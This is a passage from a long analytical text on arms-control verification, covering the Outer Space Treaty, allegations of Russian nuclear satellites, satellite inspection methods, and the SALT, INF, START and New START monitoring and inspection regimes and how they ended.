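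The treaty does not define "weapons of mass destruction". The Arms Control Association's *The Outer Space Treaty at a Glance* says governments commonly take the term to mean nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. It also notes that a ballistic missile may lawfully carry a nuclear warhead through space on its way to a target. The treaty does not ban spy satellites, conventional weapons in orbit or missiles fired at satellites from the ground. A country that keeps a nuclear weapon designed for orbit in a warehouse does not breach the treaty unless it places the weapon in orbit.

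Some analysts think the treaty's many references to peaceful purposes rule out every kind of weapon in space. The United States has interpreted "peaceful" more loosely since 1962, when Senator Albert Gore told the United Nations that it meant non-aggressive rather than non-military, according to Takaya-Umehara's *Verification Mechanism for Peaceful Uses of Outer Space*.

### What became of the Antarctic model

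American officials took the 1959 Antarctic Treaty as their model, and it gives inspectors very broad rights. Countries that take part in its regular meetings may appoint observers, who have complete freedom of access to every part of Antarctica at any time. The Outer Space Treaty kept the idea of visits in Article XII but narrowed it:

| | Antarctic Treaty, Article VII | Outer Space Treaty, Article XII |
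|---|---|---|
| What is open | All areas, stations and equipment, and ships and aircraft that are loading or unloading | Stations, installations, equipment and vehicles on celestial bodies |
| When | At any time | After reasonable advance notice and consultations |
| For whom | Observers whom the qualifying parties appoint | Representatives of other parties, "on a basis of reciprocity" |
| From above | Aerial observation at any time | No provision |

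The United States had wanted much more verification than the treaty provides. It proposed international checks on tests of space objects early in 1957, before anyone had launched a satellite. In September 1960 President Eisenhower asked the UN General Assembly to apply the principles of the Antarctic Treaty to space and proposed that the United Nations verify every launch in advance.

The Soviet Union refused. The US State Department's *Outer Space Treaty*, a short history of the negotiations, notes that in 1957 Moscow was testing its first intercontinental missile and preparing to orbit its first satellite. The same rocket was used for both, so an inspector at the launch pad would also have learned about the missile. Later the Soviet government would not discuss space separately from American missile bases abroad. In December 1961 the General Assembly settled for asking governments to report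 their launches to a public UN register.

The Soviet position changed after the test ban of 1963. That October the General Assembly unanimously called on all states to keep weapons of mass destruction out of orbit. The United States supported the resolution even though it included no verification, because it judged that its tracking systems could detect launches and objects in orbit. That estimate was reasonable, but radar that detects a satellite does not show what is inside it.

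Another American project, Program 922, might have helped verify the treaty in orbit. It would have sent interceptors to inspect satellites at close range, and its planners considered fitting the interceptors with detectors for nuclear material. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025), the programme lost its funding as budgets shifted during the Vietnam War and never flew a test mission.

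The ban also covered a weapon that neither country badly needed. A missile in a silo could reach its target in about half an hour, whereas a bomb in low orbit passes over any given target only at certain times. Each government could therefore tolerate some doubt about the other's compliance.

In June 1966 both countries submitted draft treaties. The American draft covered only celestial bodies, and the Soviet one covered all of space. The United States accepted the wider scope, and by December the two sides had settled their remaining differences, including one over access to facilities, in private talks. The ban on weapons of mass destruction therefore applies everywhere in space, while the right to visit applies only on celestial bodies.

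Even on the Moon, the right to visit is weaker than in Antarctica. Visitors must give advance notice, which gives the host time to hide things, and the treaty sets no deadline for the consultations that precede a visit. The reference to reciprocity presumably lets a state turn away visitors from a country that has refused its own. It is unclear whether a country with no lunar base can offer reciprocity. In practice, a visitor would also need a spacecraft that can reach the Moon. No state has yet had occasion to test these provisions.

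### Consulting, informing and registering

Three other provisions produce some information about what is in orbit, although none of them was written to catch a hidden weapon.

Article IX is a consultation clause that grew out of an American experiment called Project West Ford. In 1961 and 1963 the United States launched hundreds of millions of tiny copper needles to form a belt around the Earth that would reflect military radio signals. The first batch failed to spread out, but the second worked. Astronomers around the world objected that the needles might spoil their observations and that nobody had consulted them. In December 1963 the General Assembly adopted a declaration of principles that included a duty to consult before such experiments, and the treaty later incorporated that duty.

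Under Article IX, a state must hold "appropriate international consultations" if it has reason to believe that its planned activity could cause harmful interference with other countries' peaceful use of space. Another state that expects such interference may request consultations. The article does not specify how soon the talks must happen or what information governments must share, and the state planning the activity makes the initial judgment about whether it might be harmful.

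Governments have made little visible use of the treaty's consultation provision. On 11 January 2007 China destroyed one of its own old weather satellites with a missile, leaving thousands of fragments in orbit, without consulting anyone beforehand. The United States protested that the test violated the intent and spirit of the treaty. In February 2008 the United States shot down one of its own failed reconnaissance satellites. According to NTI, it notified other governments in advance and presented the shot as a way to prevent possible loss of life. This notice fell short of consultation because the other governments had no say in the decision.

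Article V more narrowly requires states to report immediately any phenomenon in space that could endanger astronauts. In December 2021 China invoked it to complain that its space station had twice been forced to avoid satellites from the American company SpaceX.

Under Article XI, which covers routine information, states agree to tell the UN Secretary-General, the public and scientists about the nature, conduct, locations and results of their space activities "to the greatest extent feasible and practicable". Each government decides what is feasible. The International Institute of Space Law submitted *An Expert Legal Analysis of Article XI of the Outer Space Treaty* to the UN's space committee in 2026. The paper counts slightly more than sixty reports that refer to the article, or about one a year from all the treaty's members combined.

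The institute blames the lack of a standard format, guidance on timing and an agreed level of detail. Many governments publish press releases instead, which are scattered and hard to search. They report mostly civilian missions, rarely mention military ones, and tend to describe only the civilian side of dual-use satellites.

*Building trust in space through greater transparency* (Khotcholava, 2026) outlines UNIDIR's proposals to a UN consultation on the article. UNIDIR recommends a voluntary reporting template, early notice of proposed missions, and reuse of the information that governments already collect when they license private operators. These steps would help operators coordinate, especially on the Moon. They would do much less for arms control, because UNIDIR wants the reports to remain voluntary and a government could still leave out its military satellites.

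The 1975 Registration Convention has firmer rules. A party must keep a national register and give the United Nations the name of the launching state, a designator for the object, the date and place of launch, its basic orbit and its "general function". It must do so "as soon as practicable", which in practice means after launch. Azcárate Ortega and colleagues report that states have registered more than 85 per cent of the satellites and other spacecraft launched so far.

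This is a good record for a treaty with no penalties, and registration helps trackers match objects with their owners. But the required description can be very vague. Russia usually registers its military satellites as carrying out tasks for the Ministry of Defence, which doesn't reveal whether a satellite carries a camera or a bomb.

### The Soviet missile that stopped short of a full orbit

The first challenge to Article IV came within a month. On 3 November 1967 Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, announced that the Soviet Union appeared to be testing a fractional-orbit bombardment system. The weapon would enter a low orbit, roughly 160 kilometres up, rather than follow the high arc of an ordinary long-range missile. It would then fire a braking rocket to drop its warhead before completing one orbit. It could approach the United States from the south, while American warning radars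 mostly faced north.

McNamara said the system did not violate the treaty because the weapon would not complete a full orbit and the test vehicles presumably carried no nuclear warheads. Critics replied that an object travelling at orbital speed on an orbital path is in orbit, even if its owner plans to bring it down early. Article IV does not say how long an object must stay up, so both readings are possible.

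The American reading protected a treaty that was less than four weeks old. The stricter reading also had a practical problem, because the Soviet Union kept its missiles in silos on the ground, where Article IV does not apply. It would have put a live warhead into orbit only in a nuclear war, when the Outer Space Treaty would no longer have mattered to anyone.

The Soviet Union deployed 18 of these missiles from 1969. American sensors tracked the test flights well enough to work out how the system operated, so the two governments eventually resolved the problem with a clearer rule rather than better detection. SALT II, the 1979 US-Soviet treaty on long-range forces, banned fractional-orbit missiles by name. The Soviet Union retired them by 1983, even though the treaty never entered into force.

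### The Russian satellite

A nuclear weapon that stays in orbit would plainly violate the treaty. In 2024 the United States said that Russia was developing a satellite that would carry a nuclear weapon to destroy other satellites.

A nuclear explosion in orbit would damage satellites indiscriminately. A nuclear device that the United States exploded about 400 kilometres above the Pacific in 1962 damaged at least a third of the 24 satellites that were then in orbit or were launched in the following weeks (Cotterell, 2026, *Is Russia about to launch a nuclear weapon into orbit?*). Much of the harm comes after the flash, because the Earth's magnetic field traps electrons from the radioactive debris and satellites keep flying through them. About 15,800 satellites now operate in orbit. The US Defense Intelligence Agency warned in a November 2026 report that such a weapon could disable or degrade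 thousands of them, according to David (2026), *Russia is developing a nuclear space weapon, US intelligence report finds*.

Russia would lose satellites too, so its interest in the weapon is puzzling. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Taking LEO Off the Board* (2026) attributes this interest to Moscow's long-standing view that destroying American satellites is part of fighting a nuclear war. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control specialist at the same institute, suggests a newer reason. In *Detecting hidden nuclear weapons in space may be possible using cosmic rays*, he told Kovac (2026) that a few nuclear explosions would be the easiest way to destroy SpaceX's Starlink satellites, which are too numerous to shoot down one at a time.

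American officials linked the project to Cosmos 2553, a satellite that Russia launched in February 2022. They said it was helping Russia to develop a nuclear weapon, but did not claim that it carried one. It flies about 2,000 kilometres up, in a region of strong radiation that most operators avoid. Russia said it was testing how equipment copes with the radiation. An American official answered in 2024 that the radiation there was not strong enough for the kind of accelerated testing Russia described. In 2025 commercial trackers reported that the satellite seemed to be tumbling and might have stopped working. Trackers could establish its orbit and spin, but neither shows what Russia built it for.

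On 24 April 2024 the United States and Japan asked the UN Security Council to reaffirm the ban in Article IV. Their draft resolution also urged states not to develop nuclear weapons for use in orbit, which would have gone beyond Article IV. Thirteen members voted in favour, China abstained and Russia vetoed the resolution. Russia said it was complying with the treaty and that the Council should call for a ban on all weapons in space. The treaty has no body of its own to hear complaints, so the Council was the obvious place to take one, even though Russia, the accused state, had a veto there.

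The charge became more specific on 23 November 2026, when three German news organisations reported that Western intelligence services expected Russia to launch a nuclear-armed satellite called Sputnik-S before the end of the year. *Is Russia about to launch a nuclear armed satellite?* (Cook, 2026) summarises their account, which says that Russia assembled the satellite several years ago and keeps it in the Moscow region. The German government said it took the reports very seriously but would not confirm them. The Russian embassy in Berlin called them groundless.

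The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Moscow Considers Deploying Nuclear Weapons in Space* (2026) treats the German investigation as corroborating earlier reporting by the American journalist David Ignatius. The corroboration is limited, because journalists in two countries may have been hearing about the same intelligence. The public has seen none of the underlying evidence. Cole's *What Happens if Russia Detonates a Nuclear Weapon In Space?* quotes Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, as saying he did not think there was evidence "that Russia is putting anything nuclear in orbit". At the end of November, the launch was still only a prediction.

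Article IX arguably applies here, since it covers planned activities as well as current ones. Any party that relies on satellites could ask Russia for consultations before a launch. Russia could repeat its denial, and the treaty would require nothing further.

### Can anyone look inside a satellite?

Many governments have regarded verification in orbit as impractical. In 2008, Russia and China proposed a treaty against placing any weapons in space, which they revised in 2014. The United States objected that the draft had no effective means of verification and did not cover weapons fired from the ground. Modern Diplomacy's *Facing Current Threats to Space Security* (2026) attributes the stalemate since then to disputes over verification, scope and the definition of a space weapon.

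Defining a space weapon is the hardest part. A satellite that can dock with another to refuel it can also ram it, so an inspector who examined every component might still not know whether it was a weapon. Azcárate Ortega and colleagues accept that physical data give only limited confidence in such cases, but argue that states can monitor behaviour instead. Tracking networks already detect tests in which a missile destroys a satellite, and could also be used to watch for one satellite approaching another.

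In 2024, UNIDIR made a similar case to the UN group of government experts considering a treaty on weapons in space. It recommended a mix of tools and argued that existing law already provides some starting points. Under Article X of the Outer Space Treaty, for instance, a state may ask to observe the flight of another state's space objects, which could help countries with no tracking stations of their own. UNIDIR also urged governments to work on the techniques without waiting for a treaty. This is sensible advice, but it does not show that the tools would catch a state determined to cheat.

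A ban on nuclear weapons in orbit is easier to verify than a ban on space weapons in general, because instruments can detect the nuclear material that makes these weapons unlawful there. However, it is difficult to get an instrument close enough to detect it.

The best time to inspect a satellite is before launch. In 1988 the Soviet Union, which had blocked such checks in 1960, proposed an International Space Inspectorate that would examine payloads on the ground. Azcárate Ortega and colleagues point to the inspections under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, when inspectors measured vehicles from outside and used sensors to image their contents. Satellite owners would worry about military and commercial secrets, though a radiation detector that gave only a yes or no would reveal far less than opening the satellite. Inspectors would also have to watch the payload until lift-off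 to make sure nobody changed it.

Space surveillance would make these checks harder to evade, though it could not replace them. The US military tracks more than 23,000 objects larger than ten centimetres. Very small satellites and large constellations remain difficult to follow, and tracking networks sometimes disagree about where an object is. But a rocket launch is hard to hide, so a country that agreed to inspections and then launched an unexamined satellite would probably attract attention at once.

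Satellites already in orbit have to be inspected there. Canada once proposed PAXSAT, a small group of satellites with sensors for determining what other satellites were for. In *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with Cosmic Protons* (2025), Areg Danagoulian of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposes a more specific method. It relies on the inner Van Allen belt, where the Earth's magnetic field holds fast-moving protons. When these protons strike heavy atoms such as uranium, they knock out neutrons, so a satellite carrying a nuclear weapon should give off a distinctive neutron signal.

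The detector could fit on a satellite about the size of a shoebox, according to *A shoebox-sized satellite could expose hidden nuclear weapons in space* (Conover, 2026). In Danagoulian's modelling, it would need about a week to identify a thermonuclear weapon from four kilometres away, according to a Chinese news report, *如何验证《外层空间条约》履约？* (孙, 2026).

Neutrons spread out as they travel, so the number reaching the detector falls with the square of the distance. If most of what the detector counts is background radiation, the time it needs rises with the fourth power of the distance. A measurement that takes a week at four kilometres would take about ten hours at two kilometres and 16 weeks at eight.

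This method has been calculated but not tried in space. It should work best inside the radiation belt, where Cosmos 2553 flies, because a satellite in a lower orbit meets fewer protons and would give a weaker signal. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026) explores an alternative in which the inspector supplies the radiation and measures the response. Finding uranium would not prove that a satellite carries a nuclear weapon, because the treaty allows nuclear reactors in space and they contain uranium too.

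Under Article VIII, a satellite remains under the jurisdiction and control of the state that registered it, so nobody else may open or move it. The treaty does not forbid flying alongside, but close approaches are also politically risky, because a military commander who sees a foreign satellite take up position a few kilometres away may reasonably suspect an attack. The target could also move away.

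Inspection in orbit might also come too late. According to Cole, the German reports said that Sputnik-S could be operational soon after launch. An inspector that needed days to reach it and a week to take measurements might not confirm the violation until the weapon was ready for use. Confirmation would still help other governments decide how to respond, but only a check before launch could keep the weapon out of orbit.

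Three research organisations brought experts together in Geneva in May 2026 to discuss these options. Their June report, the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *Verifying the Prohibition on the Placement of Nuclear Weapons in Outer Space* (2026), found that the ban could be strengthened, though probably not by renegotiating the treaty. An amendment would in any case bind only the states that accepted it, so Russia could decline. Secure World Foundation, one of the three organisations, describes a layered system as the more practical path.

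In a second report in November, the three organisations called verification feasible but challenging. Cotterell lists some of its suggestions: countries could test detection methods together, agree in advance how to handle disputed evidence, and invite one another to inspect satellites before launch. Such an invitation needs no new treaty, so Russia could invite inspectors before its next military launch, although a clean result would cover only the satellite they inspected.

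## From SALT to New START: counting missiles by satellite, data exchange and inspection

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to use satellites to check each other's missiles, though they never agreed to inspections of the satellites themselves. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced two agreements that May. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited each country to two missile-defence sites with up to 100 interceptors each, and a later protocol cut this to one site. The Interim Agreement, usually called SALT I, stopped both countries from starting to build new silos for intercontinental missiles and capped the number of missile launchers on their submarines.

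Later treaties covered things that a camera in space cannot count, so negotiators added other checks:

| Agreement | What it limited | Main checks |
|---|---|---|
| SALT I and ABM Treaty (1972) | Launchers, missile defences and large radars | Satellites, protected by a rule against interference; a commission for doubts |
| INF Treaty (1987) | All ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500–5,500 km | Inspections and permanent monitors at factory gates |
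| START I (1991) | Launchers, and a fixed number of warheads assigned to each | More inspections; exchange of data from missile tests |
| New START (2010) | Launchers and the warheads actually on them | Warhead counts on individual missiles; a serial number for each missile and bomber |

### What a satellite could count

American confidence in satellites came from a decade of photographs. From 1960 the CORONA satellites covered huge areas at low resolution, and from 1963 the GAMBIT satellites took close-ups of selected targets. Both returned their film to Earth in capsules. By 1968, according to The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites*, analysts could state flatly in an intelligence report that the Soviet Union had established no new complexes for intercontinental missiles in the past year, because they trusted CORONA to have photographed any that existed.

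Missile silos take a long time to dig and cannot be moved, so they are easy to count. SALT I therefore limited launchers but not spare missiles or warheads.

Satellite monitoring was expensive. In the spring of 1969 the Nixon administration cancelled HEXAGON, the planned successor to CORONA, to save money. It reversed the decision partly because a CIA official showed that the American proposals for SALT all depended on HEXAGON's photographs. The National Reconnaissance Office, which ran the satellites, estimated that in the most demanding case it would have to launch six HEXAGONs and six GAMBITs a year instead of four of each. The extra HEXAGONs would search built-up areas for mobile missile defences.

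Missiles with several warheads, each aimed at a separate target, were a harder problem. American officials considered a ban on testing them, which monitors might enforce by watching for rockets that released more than one object in space. But reconnaissance satellites also released several objects, since each HEXAGON carried four film capsules. Colonel Lew Allen compared the warheads with the objects satellites released by weight, drag, propulsion, and time and place of release, and found no reliable way to write a ban that covered only the warheads. SALT I did not restrict multiple warheads, though probably more because the United States led in the technology than because of this difficulty.

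SALT II, signed in 1979, addressed the problem with a counting rule. If a country had tested a type of missile with multiple warheads, every launcher for that type counted as holding a multiple-warhead missile. The treaty allowed each side a combined total of 1,320 such launchers and bombers with long-range cruise missiles. The rule overstated some forces, but the other side could apply it without opening a missile.

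Another difficulty was that neither government publicly discussed its spy satellites, yet legislators and voters needed some reason to believe that anyone could check the treaties. In May 1969 the head of NASA proposed an openly acknowledged satellite for verification. The administration did not take up the idea, and the two governments settled on the phrase "national technical means", which covered the satellites without naming them. Some negotiators came to expect too much of the satellites. One officer at the National Reconnaissance Office wrote that its representative needed to "temper the optimism" of the others.

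### Protecting the satellites, and arguing in private

Both 1972 agreements prohibit interfering with national technical means or impeding them by deliberate concealment. This rule first appeared as an informal understanding in late 1970, when the Soviet delegation was keen to protect its own satellites.

The rule made an exception for existing construction and maintenance practices. A country that had always assembled submarines under a roof could go on doing so, but a new roof might be a violation. This gave each side a baseline, because its analysts had years of photographs of the other's usual practices.

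The ABM Treaty also created the Standing Consultative Commission, where officials from both countries met in private at least twice a year. It worked well when a complaint had a practical remedy. In the 1970s the Soviet Union objected to shelters that hid work on American Minuteman silos, and the United States eventually made the shelters smaller. The United States asked about a new kind of Soviet silo, which turned out to be for launch control.

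The Krasnoyarsk radar was a much harder case. American satellites photographed it in 1983, and the United States raised it in the commission that year. The images showed that the radar was hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and faced north-east across Soviet territory. They could not disprove the Soviet claim that it was for tracking objects in space, because the same equipment can be used for both space tracking and early warning.

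In September 1987 the Soviet government let three members of the US Congress visit the unfinished Krasnoyarsk radar, but the visit did little to settle the argument. Soviet officials meanwhile complained about new American radars in Greenland and England. The dispute lasted until October 1989, when the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Soviet parliament that the Krasnoyarsk radar violated the treaty. The Soviet Union then dismantled it. American analysts had understood the main facts for six years, but Moscow admitted the violation only when it became more interested in good relations with Washington.

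### Inspectors and factory gates

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, signed in 1987, brought inspectors into the missile bases. It banned an entire class of missile, which made verification easier in one respect, because a photograph of a single missile would be enough to show a violation, as it would not be under a limit of 500. But the missiles were small and mobile, and satellites could not show how many were in storage.

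Inspectors therefore visited the declared bases to check the initial figures, and could return at short notice. They also watched the destruction of 2,692 missiles. Each side kept up to 30 monitors at one of the other's factories. The Americans went to Votkinsk, in the Urals, where the factory had made the banned SS-20 and was still making the permitted, longer-range SS-25. One stage of the SS-25 looked like a stage of the SS-20, so the monitors had to make sure that the factory wasn't shipping SS-20s as SS-25s.

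START I, signed in 1991, was a much larger undertaking. It capped each side at 1,600 missile launchers and bombers and 6,000 warheads. Mayhew and colleagues note that the treaty's inspection protocol alone ran to 74 pages. START I counted each launcher as having a set number of warheads, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, so the total was an upper limit rather than an actual count.

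To trust those set numbers, each side needed to know what the other's missiles could carry. START I required the parties to exchange recordings of telemetry, the technical measurements that missiles send to the ground during test flights. Analysts could use them to work out how much weight a missile lifted and how many warheads it released. Inspectors also looked at a sample of real missiles. According to the Federation of American Scientists, they could make up to ten such visits a year, with no more than two at any one base. After a military exercise with mobile missiles, inspectors could also visit up to 40 per cent of the bases involved to check that the missiles had returned.

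START's inspection rules included checks to prevent missiles from being smuggled out of factories. The US State Department's *Annex 5 to the Inspection Protocol START Treaty* required the host to satisfy monitors at the factory gate that any covered object it declared to be a missile was of the declared type. The monitors could also check closed vehicle compartments that were said to contain no missile.

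The inspections were meant to test the declarations. Shortly before START inspections began in March 1995, Brigadier General Gregory Govan of the US On-Site Inspection Agency told reporters that the heart of the treaty was "the information exchange" and that inspectors would trust and verify the data they had received.

### What New START kept and dropped

New START entered into force on 5 February 2011. It limited each country to 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers and 1,550 deployed warheads, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2016). The treaty counted the actual number of warheads on each missile, but it counted each bomber as one warhead however many it could carry, so the official total left out some weapons.

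The two countries exchanged full data on their forces every six months and notified each other of changes in between. Each missile and bomber had a permanent serial number, which the treaty called a unique identifier. If inspectors found a missile whose number did not match the database, they had evidence of an undeclared missile or an unreported move. Each missile they saw therefore let them check part of the database, even when they were at the base for another reason.

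In other ways the new treaty required less. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* explains that permanent monitoring at Votkinsk had ended and Russia refused to restore it. Instead, Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before a missile left the plant, so American satellites could look for it. The two sides also exchanged much less telemetry, which was less important now that inspectors counted warheads directly.

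Critics thought this was a bad bargain. START had twelve types of inspection and exhibition, and the Heritage Foundation's *New START* argued that only two of the old treaty's verification provisions survived relatively intact. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* attributes the changes to a wish to cut cost and complexity, a changed relationship with Russia and the different limits in the new treaty. The critics had a fair point about Votkinsk, because monitors at the gate could count every mobile missile while satellites might miss one. But the new treaty was stricter on warheads. START inspectors could confirm only that a missile carried no more than its assigned number, whereas New START inspectors checked the exact number the host had declared for that missile.

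Each country could carry out 18 inspections a year, and both used all 18 in 2011, according to the State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update*. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *A Decade After Signing, New START Treaty Is Working*, they had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged 19,852 notifications by the spring of 2020. That is about six notifications a day. Nine years at the maximum rate would have produced 324 inspections, so the two sides used nearly all of their quota. Notifications continued until 2023, but no further inspections took place.

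### One inspection, from notice to warhead count

Suppose American inspectors want to check a missile silo in Russia. The timetable gives Russia time to receive them but little time to rearrange its missiles:

| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| At least 32 hours before arrival | The United States announces that a team is coming, but not where it will go |
| Within 4 hours of landing | The team leader names the base and the type of inspection |
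| Within 1 hour of that choice | Russia stops moving missiles into or out of the inspection site |
| Within 24 hours of that choice | Russia brings the team to the base |

At the base, Russian officers say how many warheads each deployed missile there is carrying. The team leader picks a missile only after that, so Russia must commit to a figure for every missile before it knows which one the inspectors will check.

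The inspectors must next confirm that they are at the right silo. The host supplies the satellite navigation receivers, which stops inspectors from bringing in a disguised spying device but gives the host a chance to tamper with them. Under New START's *Annex on Inspection Activities to the Protocol to the Treaty*, the team checks for tampering by testing the receivers at two known points, one chosen by each side, then seals them in a case until it reaches the silo. The reading there must match the declared position to within 12 seconds of latitude and longitude, or about 370 metres from north to south. Neither country may interfere with the navigation signal.

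The inspectors also read the missile's serial number. Russian crew members then expose the front section, where the warheads sit. Covers hide the shape of the warheads but must let the inspectors count them. According to the US State Department's *Annex 3 to the Inspection Protocol START Treaty*, START had already given inspectors the right to watch the edge of the silo continuously during this work, so that nobody could remove a warhead before the count.

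Some of the covered objects may not be warheads. If the Russians say an object is non-nuclear, they may use a neutron detector to prove it, because plutonium gives off neutrons. The detector only counts neutrons, so it reveals little about a weapon's design. The inspectors first check that it gives steady readings of the natural background, with two measurements no more than 30 per cent apart.

If the count matches the declared number, the missile passes. If something looks wrong, the inspectors can ask for a photograph. A Russian escort takes it, with a measuring stick in the picture, and both sides sign the print. The inspectors put any unresolved question in their report, so nobody at the base has to decide whether Russia has violated the treaty. The two governments can take the question to the Bilateral Consultative Commission, New START's successor to the commission set up in 1972.

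### How much ten checks can tell

Edward Warner, who represented the US defence secretary in the negotiations, told the Senate in 2010 that such inspections would deter cheating because each side knew that the other might find a false figure, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Inspection Regime is the Key to New Start*. How strongly inspections deter cheating depends on how likely they are to find a false figure.

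The earlier example of 50 declared sites works the same way for 50 missiles, five of which have more warheads than the host declared. If inspectors choose ten at random, the chance that the first is honest is 45 in 50. If it is, the chance for the second is 44 in 49, and so on. The chance that all ten are honest is:

45/50 × 44/49 × 43/48 × … × 36/41 ≈ 0.31

That leaves the same 69 per cent chance of finding at least one overloaded missile. The chance would be 20 per cent if only one of the 50 were overloaded, and 92 per cent if ten were.

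New START's inspectors were less likely to find a violation. Only ten of the 18 annual inspections counted warheads, and each of those covered one missile or a few bombers. Russia had roughly 500 deployed missiles. If five carried extra warheads, ten random checks would find one only about 10 per cent of the time. If 50 did, the chance would be about 65 per cent in one year and 88 per cent over two. One or two extra warheads on each of those 50 missiles would put Russia 3 to 6 per cent over the treaty limit, assuming that it was otherwise exactly at the limit. Inspections were therefore much better at detecting a broad programme of cheating than a few extra warheads.

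Real inspectors might have had intelligence about a suspicious base, so they did not have to choose at random. But a cheater could put the extra warheads on submarines at sea, which inspectors could not reach, or hide missiles that it had never declared. The calculation also assumes that inspectors never miscount. Finding a missile with more warheads than declared would prove only that the declaration was false. It would not show that the country had exceeded the limit of 1,550, because New START let each side distribute its warheads as it liked.

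### The missile that ended the INF Treaty

The INF Treaty had no end date, but its inspections stopped in 2001, after 13 years. When American analysts later concluded that Russia was testing a banned cruise missile, the United States no longer had the right to visit a factory or a base. It raised the matter privately in 2013, accused Russia publicly in 2014 and named the missile, the 9M729, in 2017.

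An exception in the treaty was central to the American case. It allowed a country to test a cruise missile meant for ships or aircraft from a fixed launcher on land, at any range. In November 2018 Daniel Coats, the US director of national intelligence, said that Russia had flown the 9M729 well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher and then less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Either test might look lawful by itself, but if both used the same missile, together they gave Russia a mobile ground-launched missile with a forbidden range.

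Russia denied this and gave the range as 480 kilometres. In January 2019 it displayed the missile's canister and launcher near Moscow. American officials stayed away because seeing the canister would not reveal the missile's range. Russia also complained that launchers at an American missile-defence base in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles. Some outside experts proposed that each side inspect the other's disputed equipment, but the governments never agreed on a procedure.

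The treaty's commission met on the dispute in 2016 and 2017 without settling it. The NATO allies accepted the American finding, although the public never saw most of the evidence. The United States withdrew on 2 August 2019. Inspections might not have caught the missile, because the old rules covered only declared sites and specific factories. But they would have given the two sides a working routine for examining each other's equipment, which by then they had lacked under this treaty for more than a decade.

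### How New START stopped working

The United States and Russia paused New START inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022, as the United States tried to resume them, Russia barred inspectors from its sites, arguing that Western sanctions made it hard for Russian inspectors to travel to the United States. That November, Russia called off a meeting of the Bilateral Consultative Commission, which had handled earlier disputes, including a Russian complaint that the United States could reverse its conversions of launchers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Despite Obfuscations, New START Data Shows Continued Value Of Treaty* points out that the treaty did not require conversions to be irreversible.

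In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START but promised to keep to the numerical limits. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and responded in kind. It withheld its six-monthly data, notifications about the status and location of its forces, and telemetry, and it suspended Russian inspections, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*.

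In its last declaration, for September 2022, Russia reported 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit. Without new data or inspections, American analysts could still count silos and submarines but had to estimate how many warheads the missiles carried. The State Department later reported that Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024, but could not confirm it. An excess of that size would have mattered little militarily.

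New START expired on 5 February 2026. The parties had used its only permitted extension, of five years, in 2021. Putin had offered to observe the central limits for another year, but the Trump administration wanted a new agreement that included China. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) discusses a press report that American and Russian envoys had informally agreed to stay within the limits for six months. US officials denied that any such agreement existed.

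Lewis noted that even a sincere promise to keep the old limits would not include the old definitions, so the two sides might disagree about what counted as a deployed weapon, and neither could check. The United States, for example, had reduced the working launch tubes on each of its missile submarines from 24 to 20 to comply with the treaty, a change Lewis thought fairly easy to undo. In *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, DeCamp (2026) saw no sign by September that either country had deployed extra warheads or launchers. This is mildly reassuring about launchers but means very little for warheads, because a missile looks the same from above whether it carries one warhead or several.

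### Talks without negotiations

The two countries still have their satellites, and separate agreements on launch notices and crisis messages did not expire with New START. The satellites have less legal protection than before because the ABM, INF and New START treaties, which all contained the rule against interference, are no longer in force. The 1974 treaty on underground tests remains in force and has a similar rule, but that rule protects only the means used to verify that treaty.

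Talks on a replacement have not begun. In October 2026 Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said contact on arms control was limited to occasional meetings between officials at multilateral events, the Russian state broadcaster Vesti reported. On 19 November presidents Trump, Putin and Xi met for 80 minutes in Shenzhen and announced their dialogue on nuclear risks. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) called the agreements modest and noted that China has little reason to accept limits, with more than 600 warheads against more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia.

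In a small hint of movement, Xi's published statement did not repeat China's usual condition that the United States and Russia first make deep cuts, according to the Arms Control Association. But Trump said that morning that large American reductions would be "a hard thing" for him. The next day Ryabkov told reporters that the meeting might become a starting point, but that he saw no grounds to expect formal talks, either between Russia and the United States or among all three countries (RIA Novosti, the Russian state news agency).

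The record since 2019 suggests that a verification system can survive considerable hostility between the parties, but not a decision by one of them to stop taking part. New START inspections continued for six years after Russia annexed Crimea, then stopped because of the COVID-19 pandemic. Restarting them required visas, flights and a meeting of the commission, and Russia could refuse each of these. American officials detected the refusal at once and reported it accurately, but the treaty gave them no way to reverse it. They could only respond in kind or withdraw, and both would reduce what they knew about Russian forces.

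The old inspections left both militaries with years of detailed records about each other, but these become less useful as missiles move and crews change what they carry. The people who know how to negotiate and run such a system are also growing older, and Mayhew and colleagues warn that the skills may be missing when governments want them again. Their centre in Vienna has tried to preserve some of these skills by bringing 25 diplomats, officers and officials together for three days of practice, including a simulated negotiation on how to verify the nuclear warheads themselves.

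## Nuclear safeguards and the chemical and biological conventions: checking industries with lawful uses

Power stations use enriched uranium, waterworks use chlorine and vaccine makers use bacteria. A government that wants weapons can start with the same materials and much of the same equipment, so finding them does not by itself prove a violation. Finding an undeclared long-range missile does, because it has no civilian use.

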